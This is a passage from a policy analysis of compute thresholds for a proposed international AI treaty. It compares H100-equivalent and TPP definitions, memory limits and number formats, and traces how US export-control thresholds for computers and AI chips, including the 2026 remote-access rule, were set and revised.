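The limit also leaves most hobbyists unaffected, since few individuals own sixteen H100s. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the amount to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory and puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that ratio, it would take between 48 and 160 home machines in one place to exceed the limit. The number format also matters. On 32-bit numbers (FP32), a high-end gaming card such as the RTX 5080 runs at about 50 trillion operations per second and an H100 at 67 trillion, so a treaty that counted FP32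 performance would cover a room with 22 gaming cards.

Small clusters are hard to find, which pushes the threshold up. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, that those with 10,000 probably are too, and that 1,000 is uncertain. They expect detection to become quite difficult below 100 chips, so they concede that a threshold of 16 will be hard to enforce. They also worry that people will assemble clusters from loose chips, and ask governments to make reasonable efforts to track sales of more than one H100-equivalent. This would cover the sale of a single B200 but not of a single H100, so a buyer could collect H100s one at a time.

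### Two published versions

A second version of the definition, in *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory limit. It also rounds the H100 to 990 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,840 and a limit for sixteen chips of 253,440, compared with 253,184 in the version by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H200s, at 15,832 each, total 253,312, so this 0.1% difference in rounding means they would need inspection under the version by Scher and colleagues but not under the website's.

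According to a note on the website, 16 is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe. The drafters think 16 is probably safe for some time, and both versions leave open the option of lowering the limit to eight.

The memory limit makes a much bigger difference than the rounding. Scher and colleagues added it to prevent illicit distributed training, in which someone splits a large run across many small sites. More memory helps with this because each site can hold more of the model. If a model stores each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 16 bits, 1,280 GB can hold 640 billion of them, before counting the other values that training has to keep. H200s and MI325Xs have far more memory than H100s, so without the limit an owner could hold a much larger model with the same number of H100-equivalents.

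### Is 16 too low?

One critic of the draft thought the limit of 16 H100s was needlessly strict. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Those runs had caused no catastrophe, so the critic proposed a limit of about 64 H100s. Even if better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold, 64 H100s would need around fifty years to reproduce one of those runs.

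The drafters replied that most of the difference came from their training ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less compute than the runs the critic had in mind. They added that the calculation should use the H100's FP8 speed, about twice its FP16 speed, because developers have begun to train with 8-bit numbers.

The reply is fair, because the right size for an unmonitored cluster depends on the training cap. With FP8, the critic's 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, which is too fast if training becomes dangerous at that level. The critic's tenfold allowance for better algorithms also looks small for a treaty meant to last decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and at that rate the allowance would run out in a little over two years. Their draft also restricts algorithm research, so progress should be slower, but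 nobody knows by how much.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws the line far higher. It covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Two thousand H100s, at FP8 and 50% utilisation, would take about eight years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP but less than six days to perform 10^24. A regime with that threshold could supervise the companies that build the most advanced models but could not enforce MIRI's ban.

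### A factor of two between the chip limit and the training ban

The draft counts low-precision operations differently in its two limits. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so an FP8 operation counts half as much as an FP16 operation. For the training ban, Scher and colleagues count a run in either FP16-equivalent operations or operations of the format actually used, whichever total is higher, so every FP8 operation counts in full.

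An owner who stays at 16 H100-equivalents and trains at FP8 therefore approaches the ban twice as fast as the FP16 speed in the definition implies. That is why sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at FP8, but four years at FP16. At FP4, which Blackwell chips support, the gap becomes a factor of four:

| Number format | Operations counted towards the ban, per H100-equivalent and second | Time for 16 H100-equivalents to reach 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation |
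|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 989 trillion | 4 years |
| FP8 | 1,978 trillion | 2 years |
| FP4 | 3,956 trillion | 1 year |

Which rule is mistaken depends on how much an 8-bit operation contributes to training. If a model learns as much from it as from a 16-bit operation, the training rule is right and TPP understates what the chips can do. If developers need extra operations to make up for the lost precision, the correct count is between the two rules' figures. Developers mostly use FP4 to run finished models, so the last row shows a possible future problem more than current practice.

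One advantage of the rule for training runs is that a developer cannot reduce a run's counted size by switching to shorter numbers. The simplest way to make the cluster limit match it would be to define the H100-equivalent for training by FP8 speed alone, 1,979 trillion operations per second. A B300 would then count as 2.3 units instead of 3.5, and the time needed to reach the ban could be calculated directly from the number of units. Keeping TPP and cutting the limit from 16 to 8 would restore the four years at FP8, but not at FP4.

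### Chips with the same score and different abilities

TPP measures peak speed, and training runs fall well short of it. A treaty could live with that if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but how far a chip falls short depends on its memory, its links to other chips and its software. The H200 shows the problem clearly. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and much better memory:

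| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Bytes read per thousand FP16 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 4.9 |
| MI325X | 1.31 | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s | 4.6 |

The think tank IAPS explains in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that more memory bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. It also helps with "mixture of experts" designs, in which only part of the model processes each input. A cluster of 16 H200s is therefore better for training than a cluster of 16 H100s, although both count as 16 H100-equivalents.

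How much better an H200 is than an H100 depends on the weight given to memory. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* rates chips against the H100 on arithmetic (35%), memory size (20%), memory bandwidth (25%), links between chips (15%) and power (5%). With these starting weights, an H200 would count as roughly 1.2 to 1.3 H100s, depending on whether one adds or multiplies the weighted scores. The weights come from industry experience and have not yet been calibrated, so this is only a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but think it matters less than operations per second, and they prefer the H100-equivalent because people already use it.

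Training and inference (running a finished model) need different things from a chip, so one number cannot rank chips correctly for both. A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s at FP8, the format that developers increasingly use for training, and as 3.5 by TPP. If each chip runs a finished model in the shortest format it supports (FP4 for the B300, FP8 for the H100), the B300 performs seven times as many operations per second. A negotiator who wanted to limit the number of AI agents that a country could run would greatly underestimate the B300 by using 2.3, while 7 would overstate what the chip adds to a training run.

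Chips specialised in very short numbers could be undercounted even more. A chip that performed 10,000 trillion operations per second, all on 2-bit numbers, would have a TPP of 20,000, or 1.26 H100-equivalents. It would perform about five times as many operations per second as an H100 does at FP8, and that speed would be useful if developers learned to run good models in 2 bits. Measured by FP16 speed, the chip would count as zero, because it could not perform FP16 operations. A chip that used only additions and no multiplications would have no MacTOPS to report under either measure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records the opposite complaint from American officials, who replaced an older measure of computer performance partly because it included operations on short numbers.

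### Designing a chip to suit the formula

Once a formula determines how many chips an owner may have, manufacturers have a reason to improve whatever the formula leaves out, as they have already done in response to export rules. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the 2023 export rule added a measure of performance density, roughly a chip's performance relative to its size, to stop buyers from using many small chips in place of one restricted chip.

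That trick would not work against a cluster limit, because two half-speed chips add up to one H100-equivalent. But a maker could add memory or faster links, neither of which raises TPP. It could also make the chip faster by skipping zeros, a gain that the word "non-sparse" excludes from the count. NVIDIA claims that this only doubles the H100's speed. If a later chip ran real models four times as fast by skipping zeros, none of that speedup would count.

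A maker could also sell a chip at reduced speed and unlock its full speed later, for example through a software update. Testing the chip as it leaves the factory would not detect this, so inspectors would need a rule that rates each chip by the highest speed its hardware can reach.

### Several limits, a benchmark or a list of chips

One response is to limit several quantities and apply whichever limit is strictest. Scher and colleagues do this with speed and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does it for exports to China. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that pass both tests, though the MI325X is only 1% below the TPP limit.

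Limits on several quantities stop a maker from gaining much by neglecting one of them. They also change the effective size of the allowance in ways that negotiators may not expect:

| Chip | Number allowed by speed | Number allowed by memory | Allowance in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| MI325X | 12 | 5 | 6.6 |

An owner of MI325Xs could keep only five of them unmonitored, which is about 40% of the computing capacity that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents suggests. That errs on the side of safety for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training, but it gives anyone who buys AMD's chips a grievance. As newer chips carry more memory, owners will more often reach the memory limit first, and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents will become a formality. Some parties might prefer that, since 1,280 GB is harder to misread than a TPP score.

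A benchmark would account for memory, links and software together. The parties would agree on a model to train, time it on each chip, and use the ratio to the H100's time as the conversion factor. This would measure what the treaty is meant to limit more directly than any formula, but it would be hard to run between rivals. Chipmakers tune their software to score well on commercial benchmarks, whereas a chip's owner under a treaty would want a low score and could easily get one with badly tuned software. Scores would also drift upwards as programmers learned to use a chip better, so the same machine could be legal one year and over the limit the next. Results also depend on the workload. NVIDIA's 25-fold efficiency claim for the GB300 is more than five times what rated speeds imply, which gives an idea of how far two tests can diverge.

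An easier compromise is to adjust the formula to account for the speed that chips typically achieve. American export rules already do this for general-purpose computers. They multiply the peak speed of some machines by 0.9, based on the share of peak speed that such machines had reached on relevant applications. A single correction for all AI chips would do little good, because it would cancel out in any ratio to the H100. A separate correction for each chip model would bring back most of the arguments about benchmarks.

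The third possibility is an annex that lists chip models with agreed conversion factors. Inspectors would identify the chips in a building, look up their factors and add up the total, without having to measure speed or interpret "or" in a definition. Specialists would argue over the B300 once, before any inspection. Definitions of computing speed do cause such disputes. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed a draft handbook on how to interpret an earlier bit-processing rate for computers that US export rules relied on.

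New chips appear faster than diplomats can meet to add them to the list. The treaty would need a default factor for unlisted chips, and it should be unfavourable to the owner, perhaps the highest factor of any listed chip. Owners and makers would then have a reason to submit new chips quickly. A default of 1.00 would give them a reason to delay, because an owner could fill a building with the newest chips and have each counted as one H100 until it was listed.

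The most workable arrangement seems to be a list of conversion factors calculated by formula, with separate columns for training and inference, alongside a limit on total memory. Inspectors would not have to measure chip performance, and the parties could still correct the factor for a chip that the formula plainly misjudges. A party requesting a correction could submit benchmarks as evidence.

### Who would set the factors

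Chip designers know their chips' speeds best, but they have an interest in the conversion factors, as do governments. China would gain from low factors for Huawei's chips and the United States from low factors for NVIDIA's, while a country with many old chips would want high factors for the newest ones. Scher and colleagues would have an international technical body propose changes to technical definitions, subject to a veto by the United States and China.

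The body would need tested figures, and the 2026 US rule offers a model for getting them. Before a shipment leaves for China, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory size, though it may test only a representative sample from each batch. The exporter must also report the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change in specifications since its launch, which would help to expose a chip sold at a temporarily reduced speed.

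The laboratory has to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal. China would not accept an American laboratory's test results for Huawei chips, and might not accept them for NVIDIA's. A treaty could have one laboratory in each country test the same samples and publish both results, or use a laboratory in a third country that both sides trust. Most of these quantities are easy to check, so two competent laboratories should agree closely on them. They would be more likely to disagree about achieved speed, which is another reason to keep it out of the basic factor.

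### When the H100 is obsolete

Buyers have almost stopped purchasing H100s, but an H100-equivalent based on TPP or FP16 speed is a fixed number, so it will remain usable after the last H100 is scrapped. A benchmark-based unit is more fragile because laboratories would have to keep a stock of working H100s, with their original software, for as long as the treaty lasted.

Even a fixed number can lose its meaning if developers change how they use chips. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so there is no like-for-like ratio between it and a newer chip at FP4. If developers moved their training to 4 bits, the conversion would depend entirely on assuming that a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. The parties would then need to redefine the unit in the new format, as they would today if they moved from FP16 to FP8.

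*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* allows for replacing the reference chip. A treaty that did so would have to convert its limits at the same time. Sixteen H100-equivalents are 7.2 B200-equivalents by FP16 speed, so changing the reference chip to the B200 and leaving the limit at 16 would more than double the computing power that anyone could keep without inspection.

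## How US export-control thresholds have been revised

With a common unit, inspectors can add up chips of different makes, but governments still have to decide when to change the limit. US export controls provide the longest record of such changes for computers. Sellers need a licence to ship computers above a set performance level to certain countries, and officials have had to keep changing that level as ordinary machines reached it. They have used three measures: Composite Theoretical Performance until 2006, Adjusted Peak Performance after that and, for AI chips since 2022, the product of speed and bit length that became TPP.

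### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

Composite Theoretical Performance measured a computer's peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in its September 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher figure meant more raw speed but did not show how fast a machine would run a particular program.

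In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world's countries into four tiers. Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, covered countries that might pose security and proliferation risks, according to GAO (1998), while exports to the "terrorist countries" in tier 4 were essentially prohibited. Military buyers in tier 3 needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers for any above 7,000. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the levels five times in two and a half years.

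| Announced | Tier 3, military buyers | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years, or 73% a year. A common rule of thumb for processors in that period, a doubling every eighteen months, gives a 16-fold rise. The threshold grew faster than single-processor performance partly because manufacturers were also putting more processors into each server. The whole increase came in the last two and a half years, after three and a half years without change.

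McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) estimated in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that most new desktop computers in 2004 performed at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. That was three to six times the level at which a Chinese military buyer had needed a licence in 1996. If the 1996 thresholds had stayed in force, selling such a buyer an ordinary desktop PC would have required a licence.

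### How the levels were decided

The main argument for each increase was that foreign buyers could already get comparable machines elsewhere. American companies dominated the market but had foreign competitors, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that several industry groups warned controls would only send customers to them. The increases came so close together because the Clinton administration reviewed the levels every six months from 1999.

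Congress made the process slower and more formal. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required the president to notify Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to report sales to tier 3 countries. The president's report had to explain how easily foreign buyers could get computers of that power, what military uses the new level would allow, and how those uses would affect national security. The increase could take effect only after a waiting period, which was 180 days at first and later 60. A level announced in July 1999 could not take effect until January 2000, and the president announced the next level in February.

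Some members of Congress wanted to drop these requirements. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the part of the act that dealt with high-performance computers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls, added an international step to revising thresholds. It replaced CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War committee, in 1996. Its members negotiate changes to shared lists of controlled goods each year and adopt them by consensus, usually in December, so any one member can veto a change. Each government then writes the changes into its own law. Members tend to agree more easily on relaxing a control than on tightening one, because looser controls benefit their own exporters.

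### A floor and a ceiling

In the mid-1990s the US government drew on a Stanford University study for a principled way to choose the number. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, set out to test the premises behind the controls and to find which thresholds were still viable. Their framework has two bounds:

- The floor is the performance of the best computers whose export governments cannot effectively control. A small machine that thousands of dealers sell will reach any country that wants it, so a threshold below the floor burdens sellers without denying anything to buyers.
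- The ceiling is the performance that dangerous uses, such as designing advanced weapons, require. A threshold above the ceiling lets those uses through.

A sensible threshold lies between the floor and the ceiling. The floor rises every year as computers improve, while the ceiling moves much less because a given weapons calculation needs about as much arithmetic as it did before. The gap therefore closes over time.

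If the floor passes the ceiling, no threshold can work. Governments then have to decide whether to keep the control at all, which Goodman and colleagues treat as a question of whether controls are still desirable and feasible. They identified near- and medium-term problems that might undermine the premises of the whole regime. The answer also depends on the use, because each use has its own requirement and a rising floor passes these requirements one at a time.

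The ceiling was hard to find even for nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that many experts thought commercial computers were good enough to design new ones. Simulating a nuclear explosion took more computing power, but it also took data from real tests, which the few countries that had it guarded closely. A country with that data could use a faster computer to replace some tests and hide its progress. Some battlefield software ran on ordinary laptops, so the computing power it needed was already below the floor.

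### What the auditors criticised

GAO reviewed the threshold increases repeatedly between 1998 and 2002 and was rarely satisfied. In 2000, it testified that it could not assess the July 1999 levels because the administration had justified them by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. The Commerce Department also defined "high-performance computer" circularly, as a computer that exceeded the threshold.

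GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found that the January 2001 increase was inadequately justified. The president's report acknowledged that foreign countries would get more computing power by linking machines, but it did not cover all the military uses of computers at the new level or say how they would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS on similar grounds, because the supporting report focused on the availability of such computers. In the Stanford framework's terms, presidents had measured the floor several times without doing much to measure the ceiling.

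The auditors' other main criticism was that the system controlled individual machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called it ineffective because a country of concern could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster that performed above the limit. By the 2004 desktop figures, 16 to 32 ordinary PCs added up to 190,000 MTOPS on paper, although a real cluster would have been slower than its peak figure, especially on problems whose parts have to exchange data constantly. In later testimony, GAO described MTOPS as "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a licence, and it repeated its recommendation that the government convene a panel of experts.

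It took about five more years to adopt a new measure. The Wassenaar members chose one based on teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second), and the United States added it to its own rules in April 2006.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations use. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results:

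APP = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The measure that replaced MTOPS is expressed in weighted teraflops. It multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for ordinary processors, which usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed on scientific work. Machines linked by ordinary networking equipment still did not count as one computer, so the change addressed the complaint that MTOPS was outdated better than the complaint about clusters.

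The 2006 threshold for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops. By the early 2020s, a series of increases agreed at Wassenaar had raised the general control level to 70 weighted teraflops, about 93 times as high. That is growth of about 35% a year over roughly fifteen years, close to the 36% a year at which Epoch AI finds that chips have been getting faster at 16-bit arithmetic. The two figures use different number formats, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that regular revision by a technical group can keep a threshold roughly in step with hardware for a long time, as long as the revisions loosen the control.

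Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) suited weapons simulations but not AI. An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of about 30 weighted teraflops. The B300 is far better at AI but would score much lower because it has less 64-bit hardware. By 2022 American officials wanted to control chips based on their AI performance, and they could not use APP to identify those chips.

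### October 2022 and the chips that fitted under it

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, introduced a separate threshold for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

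The first number sat just below the A100, NVIDIA's 2020 flagship, which scores about 5,000. The second matched the speed of the A100's links exactly. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could escape it by changing either one, and slowing the links reduced a chip's usefulness much less than cutting its arithmetic performance. About a month later, NVIDIA announced the A800, an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar variant of the H100, followed in 2023. The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that republishes policy analysis, lists these modified chips among the reasons that the controls did not achieve all their goals.

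| Chip | Speed × bit length (TPP) | Link speed | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 |

The H800 had more than three times the arithmetic performance set by the threshold but was still legal to sell. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but programmers can work around much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

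The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its next rule that it had wanted a "calibrated approach" that would not undercut American technological leadership or unduly interfere with trade. A calibrated threshold always allows some products just below it, and a company with good engineers and a large market will find the best one.

### October 2023: two tests instead of one

The replacement rule came in October 2023, a year after the first. It dropped the link-speed condition and tested TPP instead, with a second test based on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covered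 data-centre chips that came close to these levels, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

After the A800 and H800 failed the new tests, NVIDIA designed a third chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. With 15% of the H100's TPP, it was much weaker for training. But neither test covered memory, and NVIDIA gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, claimed in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was 20% faster than the banned H100 at running trained models, and asked the government to block it immediately. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, without changing either threshold, and relented that summer.

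The threshold also began to cover consumer goods, as the MTOPS limits had. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700. Under the 2023 rule, chips not designed or marketed for data centres face lighter requirements. This reduces the problem, but officials have to judge what a chip is for.

By November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had still not raised the 4,800 TPP threshold it introduced four years earlier, although a B300 scores about eleven times as much. Instead, the Trump administration loosened the treatment of stronger chips with a January 2026 BIS rule that set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for case-by-case review, more than four times the original threshold. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that static technical thresholds quickly fall behind the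 market and cause repeated rule changes. It recommends regular updates and a standing technical advisory process.

### November 2026: a limit on rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say clearly whether renting counted. Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew quickly to serve these customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule posted on 16 November and in force since 19 November, restricts these rentals.

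A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The total adds up the TPP of every advanced chip that those customers can use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

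| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 NVL72 (72 B300s in one rack) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit, about 760 H100-equivalents, is some 47 times the unmonitored allowance in the MIRI draft. Training on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, that much hardware would perform 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days and 10^25 in five months, but would need around twenty years for a run of 5 × 10^26. The limit is therefore low for a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but high for an agreement that bans training at 10^24.

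The rule replaces two looser tests. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres larger than 10 MW. Using Epoch AI's estimates of overhead, a 10 MW building would hold about 93 million TPP of H100s or about 200 million TPP of B300s. The computing power that fits under 10 MW had more than doubled in a few years, while 12 million TPP is the same amount whichever chips the owner installs. It takes about 1.3 MW of H100s or 0.6 MW of B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new figure is less than half that, but it applies to the computing power customers can use, not to the chips shipped in a year.

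Measuring the limit in TPP changes how much computing it allows, because much of the B300's TPP score comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The 758 H100s perform about 750,000 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations per second, while the 223 B300s perform between 500,000 and 560,000 trillion. A Chinese company that trains at 16 bits would get a quarter to a third less computing power under the limit by renting B300s instead of H100s.

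The new rule handles clusters better than the old computer controls did because it adds up chips across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network. The rule still has gaps. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it leaves unclear whether separate Chinese customers of the same site count together. It also applies only to data centres outside the United States, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that a Chinese company renting in Virginia would fall outside it for now.

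BIS enforces the limit by putting the burden of proof on the data centre. If an operator will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The obligation continues after delivery. If a lawfully equipped site later rents more than the limit to Chinese customers, its operator may need a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has clear legal authority for all of this, since the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and Congress has not passed the bill that would extend the bureau's powers.

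In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Every ten percentage points of the rented supply that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power in the model by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. The result depends heavily on enforcement and on how broadly officials read an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content.

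The rule's summary gives no date or formula for revising the 12 million TPP limit, though it lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to a separate licence requirement that now covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the limit and how capacity is added up as key issues for industry to raise. After that, BIS could change the limit at any time by issuing another rule.

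### Why a megawatt limit needs the opposite revision

American officials mostly raised the older thresholds, to stop controlling goods that had become common. A treaty limit in megawatts would instead have to fall by about 29% a year to hold computing power constant if chips kept improving at their historical pace. If officials are slow to raise an export threshold, the control becomes too strict and exporters lose sales, whereas a megawatt limit that is lowered too slowly becomes too loose, which benefits data-centre owners.

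Political incentives would also be reversed under a megawatt limit. In the 1990s and 2000s, computer companies had money at stake and lobbied for each revision, adding pressure for changes that the technical case supported. With a megawatt limit, the companies best placed to notice that it had loosened would profit from leaving it unchanged. They could also reasonably object to any cut, because meeting a lower limit would mean switching off chips or replacing them early. A government that thought its rival was behind in chip efficiency would have its own reason to object.

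Delays like those in the export-control record would weaken the limits in an AI agreement. If computing power per megawatt grows 40% a year, it rises 18% during a 180-day waiting period before a revision takes effect. If negotiators left a megawatt limit unchanged for four years, as BIS has left its 4,800 TPP figure, the limit would allow 3.8 times the original computing power.

BIS has tightened its AI controls, which shows that officials can revise a limit against the interests of the companies it restricts. But it acted after gaps had opened, a year after the first redesigned chips appeared and three years after the 2023 rule left the status of renting unclear. BIS could also act alone, whereas two rival powers revising a treaty would have to agree on each cut, and the one with the better chips would lose more by agreeing.

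A limit in H100-equivalents avoids the yearly cut but would bring back the old pressure to raise the number. If the best chips' TPP keeps growing by 36% to 55% a year, a single chip will exceed 16 H100-equivalents between about 2029 and 2031. Owners could then argue, as computer makers did, that the threshold covers equipment anyone can buy. Presidents usually accepted that argument and gave little attention to what buyers could do with the extra computing power. For a treaty, those uses matter more than how easy the chips are to buy, because the computation needed for a dangerous model does not rise when chips become common.

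## Scheduled changes and formulas that adjust a limit automatically

Negotiators can avoid some of the delay and lobbying of each revision by agreeing on how limits will change before the treaty takes effect. A calendar schedule cuts the limit by a set percentage each year. An indexed limit falls as a published measure of chip efficiency rises. A rolling threshold ties the limit to a changing benchmark, such as the best chip another country can make.

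The 10 MW site from the earlier example is a common test case for these methods. It starts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and its owner always buys the newest chips, which deliver 40% more computing power per megawatt each year. The drafters want the site to stay at 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### A fixed yearly cut

To write a schedule, drafters assume that efficiency will grow at some yearly rate, *a*, and divide the limit by 1 + *a* every year. After *n* years the limit is 10 MW ÷ (1 + *a*)^*n*. If efficiency really grows at a rate *g*, each megawatt then runs 1,000 × (1 + *g*)^*n* H100-equivalents. Multiplying the two gives:

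allowed computing power = 10,000 × ((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *a*))^*n*

Suppose the drafters assume that efficiency grows 25% a year and the true rate is 40%. After five years the limit has fallen to 3.3 MW, but each megawatt runs about 5,400 H100-equivalents, so the site can run about 17,600, or 1.76 times the intended amount. A drafter could easily make this mistake, since Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of efficiency growth was 26% a year and its 2024 estimate was 40%.

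The table shows the computing power allowed after five years as a multiple of what the drafters intended. The actual rates range from 15%, roughly the recent FP16 figure for NVIDIA's flagship chips, to 55%, the long-run figure for its best chips.

| Rate assumed in the schedule | Actual rate 15% | Actual rate 25% | Actual rate 40% | Actual rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
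| 25% | 0.66 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 55% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

Even a badly chosen schedule is usually better than none. But if the schedule tightens the limit quickly while hardware improves slowly, owners would be left with a fraction of what the treaty promised them.

A schedule for chip numbers is harder to set, because estimates of growth in computing power per chip range from 36% to 69% a year. If drafters assumed the lower figure and the higher one turned out to be right, a chip limit would allow about three times the intended computing power after five years.

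If a schedule assumes that efficiency improves 25% a year and it actually improves 40%, the error grows to a factor of 1.25 after two years, 2 after about six and 3.1 after ten. Drafters could therefore set dates on which the parties recalculate the schedule from measured efficiency. But each recalculation is a new negotiation, and a party that gains from the error can stall.

If efficiency rises 25% a year, the power limit has to fall 20% a year, not 25%, to keep computing power constant, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. If drafters cut the limit by 40% a year because efficiency was rising 40% a year, the site would have only 42% of its intended computing power after five years. An annex listing the megawatts allowed each year would remove ambiguity about the size of the cut.

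A smooth schedule also fits badly with hardware that improves in jumps. Two annual cuts at the 40% rate would have halved the computing power of a site full of A100s before its owner could buy an H100.

### The quarterly quotas of the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which included a schedule for AI chips. The rule lightly restricted the United States and 18 close partners, kept a near-total ban on China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and gave every other country a quota. Rhodium Group, in *Silent Saboteurs*, infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of frontier models in the United States and in countries it trusts.

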